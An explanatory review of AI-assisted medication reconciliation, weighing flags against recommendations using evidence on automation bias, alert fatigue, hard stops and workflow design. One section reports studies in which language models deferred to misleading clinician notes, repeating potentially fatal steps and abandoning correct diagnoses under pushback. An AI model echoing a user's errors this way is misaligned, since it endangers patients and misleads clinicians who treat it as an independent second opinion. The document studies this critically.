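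Inference can only partly resolve some discrepancies. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her GP record, and the system urgently recommended starting it. The clinician realised that she must already be getting insulin, probably from a hospital through a pump, because people with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without it. A better model could make the same inference, but someone would still have to ask her or the hospital which product she used and how much before adding it to her medication list.

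Better models will therefore probably close much of the gap that Normand and colleagues measured, but the gap that matters for reconciliation is larger. Their clinician worked from the same record as the system, so they counted only failures that a person could recognise from that record. A future model could match the clinician on all 277 patients, and both could still be wrong about why the frail woman's medicines had stopped. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to ask the patients and prescribers, then check both the model and the clinician against the answers.

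## What does a recommendation do to the reviewer's own judgement?

People who work with automated advice tend to accept it instead of checking for themselves, which researchers call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, for example by restarting the invented patient's apixaban when the doctor had held it on purpose. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something that the software did not mention. If the software lists the missing apixaban and sertraline but not the furosemide shortfall, the reviewer may deal with the first two and sign off the rest.

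In breast screening experiments, readers have both followed wrong suggestions and overlooked cancers that the AI missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In another experiment, ten NHS readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them.

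Both experiments contained far more AI errors than readers would meet in ordinary practice, so they show that experts can be misled but not how often. The second result matters for reconciliation because the prompts only drew attention to findings, without recommending treatment. Flagging can still cause errors of omission, though it may reduce errors of commission.

Some of the effect has little to do with machines. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. A confident colleague might therefore mislead a pharmacist as easily as an AI system, although a colleague doesn't usually comment on every patient.

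### More automation, and what happens when it fails

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. They counted the degree of automation as higher if it reached a later stage of the four-stage model or did more of the work within a stage.

They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Leaving ties aside, tau for an experiment is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition had the better result, minus the number in which it had the worse result, divided by the total number of pairs. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. Tau is 1 if performance improves with each increase in automation and −1 if it worsens with each increase. If two pairs improve and one worsens, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

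| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

More automation tended to help performance when it worked and hurt performance when it failed. Situation awareness, people's grasp of what is going on, also tended to decline. Tau measures only the consistency of the order, so a tau of 0.509 does not mean that performance improved by 51%.

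"Failure" here means that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. In a hospital, that would be closer to a computer outage than to a wrong recommendation. Errors of omission and commission counted towards situation awareness, so the situation awareness result is more relevant to reconciliation, but it is also the weakest of the three. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, and neither of the negative results would have reached the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

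The harm appeared greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is the boundary between flagging and recommending. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but the individual results imply that only two of the six measured this outcome. The same three researchers ran both, and one was the space-capsule experiment with engineering students. This is too little evidence for a general rule about where automation becomes dangerous.

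In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the 18 experiments used students on laboratory tasks. The four with other participants show no consistent pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that Onnasch and colleagues can draw conclusions about performance from ranking conditions by statistical significance.

Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a full control-room simulator. More automation had no detectable effect on the operators' routine performance or workload, and it improved their situation awareness. This is good evidence against assuming that awareness always declines with automation. But they report no result on whether professionals cope worse when heavy automation fails.

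The nearest clinical evidence on working without the automation comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced software to flag possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without the software, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not randomise the centres, so the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, even software that only flags can make people less vigilant.

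### An experiment comparing flags with recommendations

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of output directly. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants had to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

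Some participants had no AI. The others saw output from one of two language models, and the researchers had deliberately trained one model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of those who saw output got it as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

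Participants without AI showed no clear bias. Among clinicians shown the biased model's recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention (1.01 to 2.21). Among those shown its flags, the odds ratios were 1.12 for race and 0.79 for religion, both compatible with no bias.

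Adam and colleagues also measured how strongly the output influenced decisions. The table shows the factor by which the odds of calling the police rose when the AI suggested it. A value of 1 means the suggestion made no difference.

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
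| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The biased model's influence on clinicians is stronger evidence than the racial comparison. Its confidence intervals for recommendations (1.81 to 4.40) and flags (0.57 to 1.33) do not overlap, while those for the racial comparison overlap considerably. Participants followed the recommendations much more closely than the flags, although under the instructions a flag for violence pointed to the same action.

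Flags also appear to have weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Non-experts barely responded to its flags, and clinicians responded less to its flags than to its recommendations. Some of the protection may therefore have come from people paying less attention to flags, which would be a serious drawback when the flag is right.

More encouragingly, clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. A pharmacist may get no such warning from software that makes occasional, plausible mistakes about anticoagulants.

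### How far does a crisis line resemble a pharmacy?

The most transferable finding is that wording can change how closely clinicians follow a system, even when its prediction stays the same. The size of the effect probably does not transfer, because participants chose between two actions after reading a short summary, with no records to search and nobody to phone. A pharmacist who has time to look up the last collection date or ask the doctor should find wrong advice easier to catch.

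Participants in the experiment also made unbiased decisions without AI, so they had sound judgement to rely on. A reviewer looking at an unexplained gap in apixaban, however, may have no opinion until someone supplies the reason. A flag would leave that reviewer uncertain, which is useful if they then make a phone call but much less useful if they move on to the next patient.

The violence flag was also less neutral than a note such as "on the GP record, not in the hospital orders", because it predicted what the man might do. *Owning Decisions*, an analysis of responsibility for decisions made with AI, points out that descriptive systems can still favour certain goals. A system does this if it warns about violence but not that police may endanger a patient in crisis.

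Descriptive output can also lead to the wrong treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of heart tracings that computers misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat often treated with anticoagulants. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The computer recommended no drugs, but its diagnosis made them seem necessary. Labelling a discrepancy a "probable omission" could have the same effect.

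### Pharmacists checking pills with AI

The closest experiment to pharmacy work is Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. They checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. For the AI-assisted checks, half the pharmacists saw only the AI's verdict on whether the pills matched, while the other half also saw a chart of its certainty.

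The AI was about 98% accurate in normal use, but the researchers selected extra errors to study how pharmacists responded, so its advice in the experiment was right for 82 of the 100 bottles. The percentages below are the share of pharmacists' decisions that were correct.

| Situation | No AI | AI advice only | AI advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
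| Right pills, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The "No AI" column repeats two figures because the pharmacists received no advice in that part of the experiment, so their results could not be split by whether the advice was right. The last row shows the clearest harm. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct bottle, accuracy fell by 13.4 percentage points without the uncertainty chart and by 8.4 with it.

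The third row shows the most worrying situation, because the patient would go home with the wrong pills. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions, and the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions. Lester and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty protected against this kind of bad advice, but that difference is much too small to support their conclusion.

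Displaying uncertainty seems mainly to have made the pharmacists more cautious. They rejected more bottles, both rightly and wrongly. This is probably worthwhile in dispensing, where a needless second check does less harm than giving someone the wrong drug. In reconciliation, the cautious choice is less obvious, since restarting apixaban and withholding it can both do serious harm.

Over all 100 bottles, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time when working alone, 93.1% with advice and uncertainty, and 94.2% with advice only. So even fairly unreliable advice helped slightly on average, though the comparison is not exact because the pharmacists saw a different set of images when working alone.

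Eye tracking from the same experiment, reported in Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, gives some idea of how the pharmacists used the advice. In about 42% of trials with AI, they looked at the AI's summary of whether the pills matched before looking at either photograph. They spent a median of 1.30 seconds looking at the filled bottle when the advice was wrong, compared with 0.81 seconds when it was right, so they evidently noticed that something didn't fit. However, 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations were false rejections, which give a pharmacist a reason to look again. The extra time is therefore weak evidence of what happens when software wrongly reports that everything is fine.

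The program also told the pharmacists after every bottle whether they had been right (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*). Their trust in the AI fell more after each of its errors than it rose after each success, so they had a chance to learn when to doubt it. A hospital reviewer who wrongly restarts a drug may not find out for weeks, if ever. Over-reliance could therefore be worse in reconciliation than in this experiment.

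### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

It is harder to check a language model's reasoning than to check pills against a photograph, and training in the model's weaknesses does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on using and criticising AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

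Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered some wrong advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

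The trial shows that physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that they would have done better alone. As Sánchez points out, it also doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, suggests that better displays can recover some of the loss. In it, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion, based on three other models' judgement. This group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were in effect a second opinion on each case, so their usefulness depends on the other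 models not making the same mistakes.

### When the reviewer influences the AI

Reviewers can also influence the software. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first worked on the case alone. It then saw the case again with a clinician's notes, which the researchers had written in advance, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

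When the notes came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, all 21 model versions became more likely to list it, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this increase was copying. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone, and the decline was statistically significant for 14 versions.

The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. On average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and 5% in more than half of the runs. GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. The choice of model evidently matters a lot, though later models may behave differently.

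The same could happen in reconciliation. A pharmacist might write, "The doctor probably forgot the apixaban. Should we restart it?" If the model agrees, the pharmacist may count this as a second opinion, even though the model has only repeated the pharmacist's own view. Telling the model to think independently is not a reliable safeguard, since the models in the study were told to do so.

Arguing with the model doesn't tell the reviewer much about who is right either. When a clinician's message argued for the right diagnosis, GPT-4o switched to it every time, but it also switched from a right answer to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 gave up a right answer only about 6% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only 26% of the time.

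When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, three models consistently repeated fewer harmful steps and still benefited from good notes. Reviewers who consult an LLM should therefore say when they are guessing, or get the model's answer before giving their own.

### Does good advice outweigh bad advice?

Correct advice can substantially improve decisions, so a hospital that withheld every recommendation would lose that benefit. In Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions, then saw or requested GPT-4's advice and could revise their answers. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those shown a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black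 female patient. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without AI, but reconsidering alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

The same trial also shows how much depends on the advice being right. At first, only 12% of the physicians answered the opening question correctly, by sending the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two to three days. When Goh and colleagues repeated the question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended that stress test too. This later answer would have confirmed the mistake of any physician who had chosen the test.

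People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes another trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done better if they had copied the model's answers. Automation bias is therefore not the only problem, because reviewers who distrust everything would also make avoidable mistakes.

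The pill experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate advice needs to be. For correctly filled bottles, correct advice without the uncertainty chart raised pharmacists' accuracy by 4.6 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 13.4. The two effects cancel out if the AI is right 13.4 / (13.4 + 4.6), or about 74%, of the time. It was right for 79% of those bottles, so the net gain was less than one point. This threshold applies only to that task and to errors of that kind, but it illustrates why a system that is right more often than not can still make its users less accurate.

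Sánchez offers a plausible explanation for why AI helps more in some tasks than in others. In breast screening and colonoscopy, software points to a place on an image and the doctor can quickly look there. In a difficult diagnosis, checking the model's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

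If reviewers are more likely to accept advice that is harder to check, they will lean on recommendations more than on flags. They can verify in seconds that apixaban is missing from one list, but checking a recommendation to restart it may take several phone calls. A flag's weaker influence is probably an advantage when the software doesn't know the reason for a discrepancy, but it could be a disadvantage when a simple rule settles the matter, as with an obvious tenfold overdose.

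No published trial appears to have tested flags against recommendations in medication reconciliation itself. The trials of pharmacists with LLMs, including the 16-specialty study, compared AI help with no AI help, so they don't show whether the same system would have done better by only reporting the problem.

Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give pharmacists the same discrepancies from the same system, with wording chosen at random, and include some wrong recommendations and some discrepancies the system missed. They would need to get the right answers from patients and prescribers beforehand. They should also record how often each group contacted the doctor, because a flag that reviewers ignore could leave patients worse off than a recommendation that is usually right.

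## What does flagging itself cost, and when does it fail?

A system that only flags discrepancies leaves people to resolve them all, which adds work on wards and in pharmacies that may have little time for it. If most flags are trivial, reviewers may overlook the serious ones. Flags also don't protect patients if nobody responds to them, just as a clearly displayed hold on apixaban did not protect the patient in the HSSIB case.

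### How often do clinicians override alerts?

Most of the evidence comes from software that checks prescriptions as doctors write them and warns of problems such as drug interactions. Doctors override an alert when they go ahead with the order anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%, even after adjustments that had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

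These rates may not carry over to reconciliation, because an interaction alert interrupts a doctor in the middle of an order, whereas a flag about a discrepancy between two lists can wait until a reviewer is ready.

Many overrides are also correct. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units, in which two reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. On those figures, the inappropriate overrides, fewer than one in five, accounted for more than half of these events.

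At other hospitals, the share of overrides judged appropriate has varied widely, from 29.4% to 100% in the 23 studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Reviewers agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the criteria for judging overrides. An 80% override rate could therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that the software produces mostly bad ones.

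### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means dismissing alerts because there are too many of them or too few are relevant. Override rates can't distinguish a doctor who has stopped reading alerts from one who reads a useless alert and overrides it, and only the first has alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how it measured fatigue, and that one counted alerts. They propose looking instead for a lasting fall in the share of alerts that clinicians answer appropriately.

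The usual explanation is that people who see many alerts start dismissing them by habit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The results rely partly on the nurses' own reports, and nurses on the busiest shifts may have had both more alerts and less time to read them.

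Clinicians respond to alerts that tell them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode only 37% of the warnings overall. They overrode 60% when the patient had received such a drug before and, judging by the published counts, about 4% when the patient had not. Some of the overrides for patients who had received such a drug were probably sensible, since they may have tolerated it for years. In reconciliation, reviewers will likely pay just as little attention to a harmless difference that reappears at every admission.

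Some alerts also go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared if a doctor opened the reconciliation screen before the pharmacist had finished. A similar prompt appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record of someone in hospital. Neither clinician could do anything useful with the prompt they saw except dismiss it.

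### How false flags add up

Suppose a system checks 1,000 list entries, of which 50 have a clinically important discrepancy. With a sensitivity of 96%, it flags 48 of the 50. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the other 950 entries, which makes 95 false flags. These include flags for real differences that have no clinical importance.

| Invented example: 1,000 entries, 50 that matter | 90% specificity | 98% specificity |
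|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 48 | 48 |
| False flags | 95 | 19 |
| Total flags | 143 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are real | 34% | 72% |
| Time at two minutes a flag | 286 minutes | 134 minutes |

Even with a specificity of 90%, about two thirds of the flags are false because unimportant entries greatly outnumber important ones. That share rises when problems are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 entries mattered, the same system would raise about 109 flags, and only 9% would be real.

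The time needed to review flags may be manageable. If each patient has ten entries, the 286 minutes is spread over 100 patients and comes to less than three minutes each, compared with the 55 minutes that reconciliation took per patient in the Swiss trial. But two minutes is only enough to read a flag and look at the entries. Phoning a doctor about a real discrepancy takes longer, and reviewers who save time by dismissing false flags quickly may also dismiss real ones.

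To see how much this could matter, suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of the real flags when most flags are false, but only 5% when most are real. The share of problems that they deal with is then the system's sensitivity multiplied by the share of real flags that they act on:

- At 90% specificity, 0.96 × 0.80 = 77%, or about 38 of the 50 problems.
- At 98% specificity, 0.96 × 0.95 = 91%, or about 46 of the 50.

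The comparison is biased toward the second system, because developers usually have to give up some sensitivity to get fewer false flags. Its sensitivity could fall to about 81% before reviewers dealt with fewer problems than with the first system (0.81 × 0.95 = 77%). A system that detects fewer discrepancies can therefore protect more patients. However, unlike a missed discrepancy, a dismissed flag leaves a record that someone else may notice.

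### When nothing is flagged

A screen with no flags can falsely reassure a reviewer when the software had too little to compare. Suppose the pharmacy record fails to load for the invented patient. The software then misses the differences in bisoprolol and atorvastatin, because the GP record and the hospital orders agree on both. It still correctly flags furosemide, apixaban and sertraline, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to suspect that anything is missing.

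Lists can also agree because someone copied one from the other. If the admitting doctor took the 5 mg dose of bisoprolol from an outdated GP record, the match is no evidence that 5 mg is right. The same happens when a GP copies a mistake from a discharge letter. Even software that catches every discrepancy would miss an error that appears in every list, because it would find no difference to report.

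People may check less carefully when software has found nothing, as the NHS breast screening readers apparently did when the AI missed a cancer. They have little reason to trust prescribing software that much. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025) allows an American hospital to meet the standard for its ordering system even if the system alerts doctors to only 60% of the common, serious errors in a test.

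Naming the sources compared would be more honest than reporting "no discrepancies." For example, the message could read "The GP record and hospital orders agree. The pharmacy record was unavailable." The reviewer would then know to phone the pharmacy. This doesn't help with errors that the sources share, which someone can find only by asking the patient or checking a source that wasn't copied from the others.

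### Could a more forceful alert solve the problem?

If clinicians override most alerts, one response is to make overriding harder. Researchers in Philadelphia tried this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, with 1,981 clinicians at two academic hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, an anticoagulant, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking them together makes bleeding much more likely.

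Penn Medicine, which ran the trial, calls the new alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needed both drugs. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, which was the hospitals' usual procedure.

The alert was very effective at changing orders. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of 57.2% of the near hard stops (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% of control-group alerts (20 of 148). But the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the intervention group had delays in treatment they needed, two in receiving the antibiotic and two in receiving warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of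 the four was harmed.

The trial counted any order that a clinician did not repeat within ten minutes as the desired response, so a doctor who gave up on an urgently needed drug would have counted as a success. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the near hard stop changed roughly 85 more orders and caused four known delays. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented, probably far fewer than 85.

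The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert was so sure to work that giving the control group the normal procedure would be unethical. The board was wrong, which is a good reason to test forceful designs before installing them. A reconciliation system that blocked a patient's orders until someone had answered every flag could similarly delay urgent medicines, and a hurried doctor might choose any answer that unlocked the screen.

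### Filtering and ranking

The alternative is to show fewer alerts. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested this in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units that alerted doctors only to drug interactions that were high-risk for such patients. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* adds that the trial included 9,887 patients, that intensive care stays were shorter, and that staff properly monitored more of the remaining risky combinations. This is strong evidence that removing poor alerts can make the others more useful.

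Someone had to decide which alerts were poor, though. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers published one list of drug combinations that should trigger an alert in intensive care and another of combinations that need none. A ward that monitors patients less closely might need a different list. A hospital might similarly limit reconciliation flags to high-risk drugs such as anticoagulants. That would still flag the invented patient's apixaban but could hide the missing sertraline, and stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms.

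Ranking seems safer because it keeps every alert available, but in practice a low rank can amount to removal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Share that intercepted the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
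| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

About 42% of the alerts were reminders, and 99% of those had no effect on the prescription. The hospital had downgraded alerts about drugs that did not fit the diagnosis to reminders, which the researchers consider appropriate for low-risk categories. That may be right, but such a drug could also have been meant for another patient. The pharmacists who set the levels were in effect deciding which problems doctors would act on. There is also a risk that a rank contains a guess about which entry is right.

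Filtering can also be the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If fatigue were the cause, we would expect doctors to dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate. They may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were. In that case, a clearer display would help more than a stricter filter, which could hide real dangers.

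Software that learns from each prescriber's past responses which alerts to suppress would be learning from the behaviour its developers want to correct. If a tired doctor has been dismissing real omissions for months, the software could learn to stop showing them. So far, only single-site studies have shown that such suppression is feasible.

### Do digital safety tools help in routine care?

Alerts clearly change what clinicians prescribe, but the evidence that they prevent harm is much weaker. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Improvement was less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56), which suggests that weaker designs overstated the alerts' effect. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

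*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers only interaction alerts, in eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly influenced prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34), although that interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit.

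Results from general practice are more encouraging. In *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care*, Tsang, Planner and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 randomised trials of tools that included alerts, reminders, patient messages, and audit and feedback (regular reports to practices on their own performance). The table gives odds ratios for safer prescribing, with values above 1 favouring the tools.

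| Type of tool | Comparisons | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 54 | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.64) |
| Decision support only | 22 | 1.21 (1.12 to 1.30) |
| Audit and feedback only | 7 | 1.48 (1.10 to 1.99) |
| Decision support with audit and feedback | 22 | 1.75 (1.35 to 2.25) |

NIHR Greater Manchester PSRC's *Digital tools in GP practices can help reduce patient harm, study finds* (2026), the research team's announcement, describes the overall result as a 46% improvement in medication safety. This overstates the result, because an odds ratio of 1.46 usually means a smaller change in the proportion of safe prescriptions. If 90% were safe to begin with, the odds would rise from 9:1 to about 13:1, and 93% would then be safe.

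The true effect may be smaller still. Tsang and colleagues found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and the odds ratio fell to 1.27 in the trials with a low risk of bias. The 12 trials that measured adverse events gave an odds ratio of 1.17 in favour of the tools (interval 1.06 to 1.30). Most of those trials combined several kinds of tool, which may be why their results look better than those Holbrook and colleagues reported for alerts alone.

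In 20 of the 74 trials, all involving decision support, researchers noted that the software's suggestions did not fit real clinical decisions. For example, the software could correctly identify a drug interaction even though the benefits of taking both drugs outweighed the risk. Thirty trials reported difficulties implementing the tools, such as poor integration with existing systems and lack of time. Another review, *Implementation of digital health interventions in primary care in high-income countries* (2026), found that adoption stalled wherever digital tools added to the workload.

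The advantage of adding audit and feedback is plausible because it gives a practice a second chance to act on a warning that a busy doctor dismissed. But the comparison is indirect, because different trials tested different combinations, and some also included training or payments. In 13 trials, researchers considered personal contact, such as a pharmacist leading practice meetings, to be critical. Personal contact may well be critical for reconciliation flags too, because they need someone with the time and responsibility to follow them up.

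## What does a safe workflow look like?

A flag protects a patient only if someone resolves the discrepancy and the decision reaches every medication list that other people will use. No published trial appears to have tested a complete AI-assisted workflow that does this. Researchers have tested some of the parts without AI, mainly by having trained pharmacy staff take the medication history and reconcile the orders. The other parts described here are inferred from evidence on alerts, automation bias and missing information.

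### One discrepancy from start to finish

The invented patient's GP record lists sertraline 50 mg daily. The patient collected 28 tablets from the pharmacy 12 days before admission, but the hospital has not ordered any.

| Step | Software may | A person must |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | Match the entries and detect the difference | Find any source that the software could not read |
| Show the evidence | Display each entry with its source and date, and quote relevant notes | Open the original record if something looks odd |
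| Assign | Send the flag to the ward's pharmacist and issue reminders | Accept it or hand it to a named colleague |
| Ask | Draft neutral questions | Speak to the patient or prescriber and judge the answer |
| Decide | Supply reference information on request | Choose the treatment, with the authority to do so |
| Record the reason | Keep the flag open until the form has a reason | Write the reason and any review date |
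| Update every list | Show which lists still conflict with the decision | Change the orders and get the other lists corrected |
| Tell the next provider | Draft the message and track its delivery | Approve the message and chase a missing reply |

The pharmacist asks the patient, who reports taking one sertraline tablet every morning until the fall. The admitting doctor explains that the patient's blood sodium was low on arrival. Sertraline can lower sodium, and low sodium can contribute to falls, so the doctor left the drug off on purpose but did not write down why. The doctor and pharmacist agree to keep it on hold, watch for withdrawal symptoms and review the decision in 48 hours. The pharmacist records all of this, with the doctor's name.

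At this point the GP record should stay as it is, because nobody has decided on the long-term treatment. The software should reopen the flag on the review date. In the HSSIB case, nothing prompted staff to review the hold on apixaban.

Suppose the doctors and the patient then choose a different antidepressant. The discharge letter has to record that sertraline was stopped, why, and what replaces it. The GP has to remove sertraline from the repeat prescriptions, and the pharmacy has to cancel any sertraline it is preparing. The patient has about 16 sertraline tablets left at home, so someone must tell them not to take these alongside the new drug.

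Staff easily neglect this last step. In the 2026 discharge trial by Pevnick and colleagues, pharmacists documented each of six core tasks for 42% to 73% of intervention patients. They were least likely to contact primary care doctors and outpatient pharmacies. Both hospitals had CancelRx, which notifies the dispensing pharmacy when a prescriber stops a drug. Software can reasonably send a message like that once a person has made the decision.

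Assigning each flag to a named person also matters. *An On-Treatment Analysis of the MARQUIS Study* (2019) used data from five American hospitals and found that defining clinical roles and responsibilities was one of three measures associated with fewer potentially harmful discrepancies. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues suggest that technology may do little about unclear roles, so a hospital probably needs to decide who will respond to flags before it buys the software.

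### How to write the flag

A good flag contains:

- every relevant entry, with its source and date
- the information that is missing, such as a recorded reason or the patient's own account
- the person most likely to have that information
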